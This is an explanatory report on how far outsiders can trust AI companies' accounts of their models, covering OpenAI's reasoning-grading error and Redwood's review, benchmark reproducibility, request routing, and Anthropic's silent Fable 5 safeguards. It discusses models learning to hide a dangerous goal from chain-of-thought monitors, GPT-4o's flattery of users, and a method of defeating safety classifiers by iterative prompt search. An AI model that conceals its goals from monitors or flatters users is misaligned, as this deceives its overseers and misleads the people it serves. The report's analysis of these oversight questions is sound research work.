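Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The rest concerned rare behaviour that an average score would miss. Suppose the model admitted to a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader saw, and the grader marked down only those. This would affect about 15 attempts per million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication mistake.) The overall scores would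 hardly change, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal.

Whether so few attempts could have this effect depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI kept secret for commercial reasons. Redwood called the run's size the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood speculated it might have, 15 per million would still be 150 million tokens. OpenAI did report experiments in which it deliberately graded models' reasoning. Nearly all of these had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but thought a rare admission of a dangerous goal might be easier to train away.

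Redwood's involvement improved the account because OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing it. But the review mainly assessed OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that the hidden-goal scenario was unlikely and that they couldn't share why. Redwood wrote that readers who assume OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure them should find the analysis "absolutely not convincing". OpenAI's conclusion therefore remains at level 4 (a company's own result reported with its method), though a knowledgeable critic has examined the method.

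The reviewer also suspected that other parts of training might do more damage than these accidents. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of old ones, so a tendency to leave things out of the reasoning could spread as the goblins did. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers independent evidence of a wider problem. It reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release. If monitorability is declining anyway, it is hard to tell how much of the decline in any one model came from an accident.

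### How far to trust these accounts

The most convincing way to show what caused a fault is to retrain the model with only the suspected cause changed. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-4o, it withdrew the whole update, so the return to normal behaviour doesn't show which change was responsible. The goblin account is stronger than the GPT-4o one because OpenAI directly measured which outputs the reward favoured and tracked the habit's spread during training. Together, these accounts are good evidence that a small reward can noticeably change a frontier model, but outsiders can't tell how small the reward was because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the reward weights.

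These accounts also show that companies can often trace a fault once they look for it, though this may take a while. OpenAI needed about a week to explain GPT-4o's flattery and several months to explain the goblins, even though it could find them with a word search. A model that had become slightly too reluctant to correct users would be much harder to investigate.

Readers see only the incidents that companies choose to explain, and the choice depends partly on how much an explanation would hurt the company. OpenAI could hardly ignore GPT-4o's flattery after so many people had seen it. The goblin story was funny and mostly harmless, and it made OpenAI's investigators look good, so its publication is weak evidence that the company would be equally open about a serious fault. The exposure of private reasoning was embarrassing, and outsiders could not see it, so the admission is good evidence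 that the error happened, but not that the damage was small.

Criticism can discourage such admissions. When Redwood criticised Anthropic and praised OpenAI, Anthropic had disclosed its error and OpenAI had not yet done so. A reader who compared the two companies at that point would have thought worse of the one that had been more open. Anthropic was also criticised after it answered questions from Congress about incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office called the disclosures troubling in themselves and noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. The office also noted that Anthropic had begun reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The criticism was fair, but the timing also suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt another to look for the same fault.

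Anthropic has so far continued to disclose mistakes despite criticism. In the August report, it disclosed more of them and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic has since said that it is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour beyond those in system cards. The blogger thezvi found some of the August disclosures alarming but thought moderately better of the company afterwards, having expected mistakes at least as bad and not expected Anthropic to admit them all.

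## Checking reported results by rerunning tests and training

The faults in the previous section became public because users noticed them or companies admitted them. Outsiders can also look for errors by repeating a company's work. Rerunning a test shows whether a reported score is right, while rerunning the training shows whether the method a company describes could have produced the model. Independent groups routinely rerun tests, but *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that companies supply most frontier scores themselves and that outside checks follow weeks to months after a release. Hardly anyone outside a company can rerun a frontier model's training, so nearly all the evidence from retraining comes from smaller models.

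### What moves a score

Two careful testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores. One reason is the harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and limits a tester uses to run the model. The harness matters least on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, using several prompts and randomness settings. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

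The harness matters far more when a model works as an agent, because the harness then supplies the tools as well as the prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran several models on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. It used a plain harness that gives every model the same command line, and also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports the results as percentages of tasks solved.

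| Model | Plain harness | Codex | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | Not run | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | Not run | 51.6 |

OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4 nano is 15 points higher than the model's score on the plain harness, which could look like an overstatement, but it differs from the score in Codex by only 0.3 points. Which company is ahead also depends on the harness. GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the companies' own figures, but Opus 4.6 wins by 6.2 on the plain harness. Neither ranking is simply wrong, because Epoch AI suggests using a standard harness to compare models and the leading commercial products to measure what a model can do at its best.

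CAIS also found that an agent with a command line could look up the official fix for a task in the code's history or on the internet. It blocked both routes but warned that more capable models might find others. A tester who leaves these two routes open may report a higher score that is a poor measure of programming skill.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, it will score about 60%. If a task counts as solved when any of four attempts succeeds, it will score about 97%, and if at least two of three attempts must succeed, about 65%. All three figures could be reported as scores on the same benchmark. The set of tasks can also vary. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because it had trouble running the rest.

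More reasoning effort usually raises a score, but not always. On Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated business, Fable 5 did best at "high" effort. Anthropic's system card said "max" until it was corrected, and an outsider who reran the test at that setting might have concluded that Anthropic's result did not reproduce.

For each test, Anthropic chose whether to evaluate Mythos 5 or its safeguarded version, Fable 5, and it labels which one it used. Most outsiders did not have that choice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that Fable 5's safety classifiers made it impossible to measure the underlying model directly. It adds that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score taken with them on may soon be out of date.

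The comparison columns in a release report need particular care. According to the same Anthropic card, its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards, although Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. This is ordinary practice, and rerunning every rival model on every benchmark would be expensive. But it means a table can include scores from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses, and the SWE-Bench Pro results show that changing the harness can shift a score by more than the gap between the models.

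### Company scores against independent ones

In a separate comparison, Epoch AI checked eight companies' GPQA Diamond scores against its own runs, using one leading model per company from 2025 or earlier. The reported scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's to 2.8 points above, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

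However, the test could not have detected a small exaggeration. The standard errors of Epoch AI's scores were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so a company's figure would have stood out only if it were about four to six points too high. Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap was 0.7 points. The gap was larger for the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in 2024. Anthropic reported 65% on this benchmark at release, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to settings that benchmark reports often leave out.

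A broader comparison found a larger gap. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared companies' scores with independent ones from sources including Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. Across 194 pairs of scores, each for the same model on the same benchmark, the companies' figures were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

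The average deserves some caution. Donahue explains in SPAR's *How We Built This* that a language model matched model and benchmark names across the sources, and that an audit of the project found 27 problems with the method, including a bias in which variants of a model it selected. The same page describes a gap of 0.2 points as "typical of the overall mean", which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 5.0. If most gaps are that small, a few very large ones must be raising the average, and a large gap is more likely to come from a different harness or a mismatched variant than from a company choosing slightly flattering settings. The comparison is fair evidence that companies' scores tend to be high, but it doesn't show why.

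Comparing the top scores from two lists is even less reliable. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the best SWE-Bench Pro result from Scale AI, which created the benchmark, was about 59–61%, while the best self-reported score was 80.0%, for Claude Fable 5. These figures belong to different models, so the gap of about 20 points does not by itself show that the self-reported score was inflated.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has shown that a company's reported scores can all be roughly right and still make its model look better than it is. In April 2026, CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran it on its own servers and reproduced the company's GPQA Diamond score. It then ran nine benchmarks that it had chosen in advance. The table shows some of the results, in percentages, beside those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old.

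| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | Public |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | Public |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74 | 79 | Public |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32 | 46 | Public |
| PortBench (software) | 44 | 60 | Private |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46 | 63 | Seen by few outsiders |

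CAISI read the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report as putting V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On CAISI's own set of benchmarks, V4 was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The text of DeepSeek's report claims less than its benchmark results suggest. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model's reasoning trails the frontier by three to six months.

V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public (CAISI estimated the score from a sample of the tasks), so leaked test questions may not explain why it did worse on the private tests. DeepSeek may instead have put more work into the abilities that well-known benchmarks measure. CAISI also has a stake in the results, because it belongs to a government that competes with China over AI. Choosing the benchmarks in advance is a good defence against selective reporting, but nobody else can rerun PortBench, so readers have to trust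 CAISI's results on it much as they would trust a company's.

CAISI found a similar pattern in its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It reproduced the Chinese company's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. The company had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that the company recommends. Scores fell by 5–10% without it, so a tester who skipped the prompt would have reported a discrepancy that was not the company's fault.

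Outsiders who rerun a benchmark therefore tend to get a score close to the published one, at least when they copy the company's settings. The choice of which benchmarks to publish is a bigger problem. Baack et al. (2026) describe the benchmarks that companies highlight as a curated subset of those they run internally, and rerunning the published ones can't recover the results a company left out. It also can't reveal overlap between the test and the training data, which no company in the 2025 Transparency Index adequately disclosed.

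### Llama 4 and private variants

Companies can also choose among models. The best-known case began in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. LMArena, then usually called Chatbot Arena, is a website that scores models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta's entry came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

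The Llama 4 entry on LMArena was not the model that people could download. Meta had labelled it "experimental", but many users assumed it was the public version until they tried that version and missed the entry's chatty, emoji-filled style. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to please human voters. The Decoder reports that the ordinary version did much worse when it entered the rankings. Because Llama 4's weights were open, anyone could run the public model and notice the difference. By contrast, Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Llama 4 was within the margin of error of Epoch AI's score.

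Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch, or 43 including LMArena's separate vision leaderboard. Google had tested 10. LMArena let companies withdraw a variant without publishing its score, so a company could enter many and reveal only the best.

Choosing the best-scoring variant, like choosing among tests, inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on which voters happen to turn up. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site, entered one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error imply that chance typically moves each score by about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical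 copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two scores were within the expected noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its best score. LMArena had a stronger objection to the estimated size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the advantage and reported about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the figure depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

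Real differences between variants matter too. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good in Cohere's internal tests, and they scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena argued that helping a company find its best model is good, but its votes identify the model that voters like most, which can be far from the best one, as the section on GPT-4o's flattery shows. Access to LMArena's data also helps a company prepare its models for the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that a language model, not human voters, judged that benchmark.

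LMArena changed several rules in response. Its *Leaderboard Policy* (May 27, 2025) allows only publicly available models on the leaderboard. If a company tests more than 10 variants in parallel before a release, LMArena marks the score as provisional until the public model has received 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the rankings and a list of retired models. But it did not adopt Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every variant's score. Companies may still test privately, and the provisional label does not apply if they test 10 or fewer variants.

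Readers rarely know how many variants a company tried. For any published lead, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants the company could have tried before the lead stopped being statistically convincing. That number depends on how similar the variants are. Trying very different variants makes a high score by chance more likely, while adding identical ones has no effect on a fixed set of questions because they all get the same ones right. In the paper's illustrations, 27 related variants inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would.

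Yang and Chen then examined 394 cases on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, in which one model ranked immediately above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the company had tried only one variant. Hidden variants therefore matter mainly for the few leads that would otherwise be convincing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reaches a compatible result by a different method. After correcting for luck, it lowers the top score by more than one percentage point on 7 of 14 benchmarks, and on 12 it can't distinguish the leading model from at least one other.

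Researchers seem to know that rankings are unreliable. The computer scientists in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) were sceptical of leaderboards, and one brought up Llama 4, but they still used leaderboards as a rough guide.

### Repeating DeepSeek's training

Confirming that a score is correct does not explain how the company achieved it. In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published *DAPO*, the best-documented attempt to repeat a leading company's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had reported that reinforcement learning with its R1 method brought Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The researchers started from the same model, applied the standard form of GRPO, the algorithm used for R1, and reached only 30%.

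They then made five changes, one after another.

| Change | What it does | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard GRPO | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that hit the length limit instead of penalising them | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | Lets unlikely tokens become more probable faster | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalises long answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
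| Token-level loss | Gives long answers more influence than short ones | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | Drops questions on which every answer is right or every answer is wrong | 50 |

Overlong filtering and soft overlong punishment, which both change how training treats answer length, together account for 9 of the 20 points. By default, the training program cut off answers that ran too long and gave them a bad reward, so a model could be penalized for sound reasoning that exceeded the limit. In the final version, the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily until it reaches −1 at 20,480. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A release report might omit such a penalty or mention it only as a "length reward".

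Each gain depends partly on the order in which the researchers made the changes, so dynamic sampling might have added less than 8 points if it had come first. Even so, the first and last rows are 20 points apart, and someone could describe both as GRPO.

*DAPO* says that companies concealed key technical details of their best reasoning models, and names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. It suggests that the R1 paper may have omitted details critical for reproducing the result. The 17-point shortfall is good evidence that the R1 paper did not include everything needed, especially as other groups had similar trouble. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek left out details of the algorithm, because the researchers also trained on their own set of 17,000 problems, and DeepSeek's problems may have been better.

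The final score of 50% beat DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps. That makes DeepSeek's score easy to believe, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek achieved it. DeepSeek might have used some of the same five changes, or none of them.

### Gains from random rewards

Other experiments in 2025 raised the possibility that a reward can appear to work even if it gives no information about which answers are correct. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with randomly assigned rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate that followed, reports that the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, nearly three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

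The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Most of the gain also disappeared on AIME 2025, a test newer than the model.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama, and attributed it to contaminated training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The study also found that the original model's starting score was probably too low because of how researchers prompted it. If so, some of the gain came from the model adapting to the prompt, which hardly requires an informative reward.

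Another explanation is clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. *DAPO* explains that under the usual setting, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% faces no effective limit on increases. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities regardless of correctness, and the uneven limit may make these changes slightly favor what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style resembling code, which suits mathematics problems, so strengthening that habit could raise its score.

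*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies clipping and finds that, under random rewards, it mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It argues that contamination can't explain its results because none of its training datasets appears among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That argument depends on Alibaba having listed every source, which an outsider can't confirm. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

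Later work suggests that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens instead of real problems. After 500 steps, the result differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The paper interprets this to mean that the instruction prompts the model to produce useful mathematical behaviour it has already learned, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce that behaviour.

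These findings weaken any claim that a particular reward caused a particular gain. Suppose a company reports that a new reward for careful reasoning raised its model's mathematics score by 20 points. The score might have risen by that much, and the company might believe its explanation, but a random reward might have raised the score by 15. To isolate the new reward's effect, the company would have to train the same checkpoint twice, once with each reward and everything else unchanged, and test both models on questions written after their training data was collected. Release reports seldom describe such a comparison.

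The objection also applies to *DAPO*, though less strongly. AIME 2024 took place before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the model may have seen the problems. Standard GRPO started from the same model and was evaluated on the same test, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain the 20-point improvement. Still, a newer competition would have been a better test.

It is unclear how far this applies to frontier models, because most of the experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and only one kind of task. But a comparison run is needed whatever the model's size.

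### Open recipes and the review of DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders can make such comparisons only if they have the right files. Ai2 released the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints for Olmo 3 in November 2025. Someone with enough computing power can load the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, rerun that stage with the original problems and graders, and repeat it with random rewards or different reward weights. They don't have to repeat pretraining, which takes far more data. *DAPO* also came with its code and training problems, so others can rerun its training from the public Qwen model.

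A successful rerun of a fully open recipe is strong evidence that the recipe works as described. When a developer has published only a description of its method, a successful replication shows only that the method can produce the reported score. The company could have used a different method that produces the same score. The match also covers only what the researchers measured. If a company had added a small reward for agreeing with the user, a replication without that reward might reach the same mathematics score and produce a noticeably less flattering model.

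A replication would also not reproduce the company's accidental errors. Anthropic's graders saw private reasoning because of a technical error. Nobody would have written that error into a training recipe, so an outsider who followed the recipe perfectly would have trained a model without the fault. A failed replication is also ambiguous, because the company may have exaggerated or left out a detail such as a length penalty, or the outsiders may have made a mistake.

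Only rerunning the original training could establish what happened in it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software libraries that make the model's calculations bit-for-bit reproducible. In principle, these would help an auditor who has the data and checkpoints to repeat part of the training and check whether it produces identical parameters.

Expert reviewers can examine a training method without rerunning it. Eight referees reviewed the DeepSeek-R1 paper before *Nature* published it in September 2025. *Nature* also released their reports. The referees asked whether test questions could have leaked into the training data and requested more information about safety. DeepSeek explained how it had tried to remove test questions, added results from benchmarks that appeared after the model's release, and added a section on safety testing.

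The newer benchmarks were the most useful addition, because their questions could not have been in R1's training data and anyone could run the downloadable model on them. The referees could not check the training in a comparable way, because DeepSeek did not release the full training data or the code for its training run. They could judge whether DeepSeek's account was plausible and complete, but not whether the run had gone as described.

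## What happens between a request and an answer

A tester who downloads DeepSeek-V4 knows which checkpoint is running and with what settings. Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude knows much less, because the company's software picks a model and its settings for each request. The company can change that software at any time without retraining anything. Even an accurate release report may therefore describe a model that a particular user seldom reaches.

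### The path of a request

Most requests go through some version of the following steps, though companies arrange them differently and some services have no router.

| Step | What may change | What users usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Account and usage limits | The models on offer; a weaker one may take over at a limit | Help pages list the models for each plan |
| Safety classifiers | Whether the chosen model answers at all | Anthropic announces fallbacks; OpenAI has switched models without notice |
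| Router | Whether a fast model or a reasoning model answers | Sometimes a label or a visible reasoning trace |
| Model version | The model behind a name such as "Latest" | Release notes; some API customers can request a dated version |
| Effort setting | How long the model reasons | The current setting, but not always a change of default |
| System prompt | Tone, length and safety instructions | Seldom anything |
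| Precision | How coarsely the service rounds the parameters | At most a general statement |
| Hardware | Which chips do the arithmetic, and with what software | Hardly ever anything |

A user's plan alone can determine which model answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, in late November 2026 people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, got GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, even when they pressed "Think" for a harder question. A Plus subscriber who chose GPT-6 got GPT-6 Sol, although the menu didn't label it Sol. In ordinary chats, GPT-6 Astra, the model named in the title of OpenAI's system card, answered only at the "Pro" setting, which Plus doesn't include. Two people who say they use GPT-6 may therefore be using different models.

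OpenAI names the replacement model for some usage limits but not for others. When someone on the $200 plan uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. When users reach other limits, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model".

The model can also change while the user's selection stays the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* records that the menu entry "Latest" meant GPT-5.4 earlier in 2026. By late November it meant GPT-6.2 for users who had received the update. OpenAI let people choose between the Astra and Sol versions of GPT-6.2 in its coding and work products, but didn't say which version answered ordinary chats.

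Anthropic warns in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that safety classifiers examine files, search results and saved memories as well as the user's question, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. The classifier may also depend on where a customer bought access. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated its biology classifier in its own products first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so for a time customers could use the same model under the same name with different safeguards.

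Precision and hardware have subtler effects. Different chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, which slightly changes the probability of each token. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model writes, and everything after that may then differ.

### GPT-5's router

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that the router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and the user's explicit wishes, such as "think hard about this". The company continued to train the router on records of when users switched models themselves, which responses they preferred, and which answers proved correct.

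Like the accounts of rewards in earlier sections, OpenAI's description lists the signals without their weights. OpenAI also didn't disclose what share of requests went to each model, how complex a question had to be to change the choice of model, or whether the cost of an answer or the load on its servers affected that choice. The preference signal is a possible weakness, because users' ratings had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery earlier that year. A router trained on similar feedback might learn to choose the model people liked better even when the other was more often right, although there is no public evidence that this happened.

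The share of requests routed to each model matters because the models differed considerably. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the reasoning model answered 55% correctly without web access and the fast model 46%. The small reasoning model that took over after a usage limit answered only 22% correctly, but it also gave fewer wrong answers than the full reasoning model, 26% against 40%, because it declined to answer more often. ChatGPT can normally search the web, so these gaps were probably smaller in everyday use.

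OpenAI reported these scores separately for each model, so working out the accuracy of ChatGPT as a whole requires knowing what share of questions the router sends to each one. The combined score would be about 47% if the router sent 10% of such questions to the reasoning model and the rest to the fast one, and about 54% if it sent 90% to the reasoning model.

A few days after the launch, Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. They complained of inconsistent answers and a loss of control. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing, raised usage limits and brought back GPT-4o for paying users. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies routing, suspected that the system sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, but couldn't confirm it because OpenAI had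 published so little about the router.

The company soon added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes alongside the automatic one. The Decoder reported that users could also see which model had written an answer by hovering over the regenerate button. This was an improvement, though only people who knew where to look would have benefited.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the most informative figures on the router's effect. He said shortly after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users, and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The figures appear to count people, not requests, so someone who got one reasoned answer and fifty quick ones might count the same as someone who got only reasoned answers. Readers also can't tell from the figures which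 subjects the router treated as hard.

### Sensitive conversations and the retreat from routing

In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing the router on conversations that touched on sensitive or emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

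Users got no other notice, according to The Decoder. Some found that a variant called gpt-5-chat-safety was answering harmless personal messages, and that another, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to handle messages that might be requests for something illegal. OpenAI had first presented this kind of routing as help for people in acute distress, so these findings suggest that it applied much more widely than users would have expected.

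Asking ChatGPT which model was active was an unreliable way to find out. Because the system chose a model for each message, the model that answered the question might not have written the previous reply. Questions about the model's own persona could also cause a switch, so asking may sometimes have changed which model was active.

OpenAI then changed where it sent these conversations, announcing in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that sensitive parts of chats with a non-reasoning model would go to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, so that people in distress got help sooner. Either choice is defensible, since a reasoning model may respond more carefully but can take much longer. A user who noticed a change in tone would have had no way to connect it to this decision.

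In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free and Go users, who then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI said in its release note, which the website devicebase copied, that the aim was "to maximize choice", and told *WIRED* that these users preferred the standard chat experience. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder pointed out that reasoning was also expensive for OpenAI. These explanations are compatible, but a company that wants to save money has an obvious reason to emphasise choice.

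The change also ended the special handling of distressed users on those plans. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks, which is a level 4 claim at best.

Routing continued for paying customers. With GPT-5.5, the Instant setting could pass a request to the Thinking model, sometimes without showing a reasoning trace, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also let administrators of Enterprise accounts redirect the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model, Thinking mini, so an employee's answers could depend on a setting the employer chose.

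With GPT-6, OpenAI has returned most of the choice to users, who set the amount of thinking with a slider. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said that on the Plus and Pro plans, Instant would not move to a higher thinking level by itself, even if the user typed "think harder", but that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". By late November, OpenAI had removed both statements. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI had ended the safety switching or only shortened the text.

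### Fable 5's visible and hidden limits

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its announcement listed three subjects on which classifiers would hand a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training on its answers). Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. The announcement left out another restricted subject, which appeared only in a 319-page system card.

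That subject was the development of frontier language models, including the systems for training them and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would continue to answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage. It lists three methods:

- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives;
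- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of parameters.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few organisations could still be large. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, the limits would affect about 30% of their requests. The proportion would be smaller if those organisations used Claude more than most. Only Anthropic could check the estimate, because nobody else could tell which answers it had weakened.

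### Why Anthropic hid the limits

Anthropic said it imposed the limits because Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the company expected some developers to ignore them.

Anthropic explained the secrecy only after people objected. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company argued that attackers can probe a visible safeguard to see what gets through, so making one robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and would let it release the model sooner.

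This argument has some technical support. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points to a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that defeats classifiers by trying many prompts and using the ones that get flagged to guide the next attempt. This search is much harder when the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer. But the post also raises the question of why Anthropic did not use silent safeguards for cyberattacks and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous, if silence works better.

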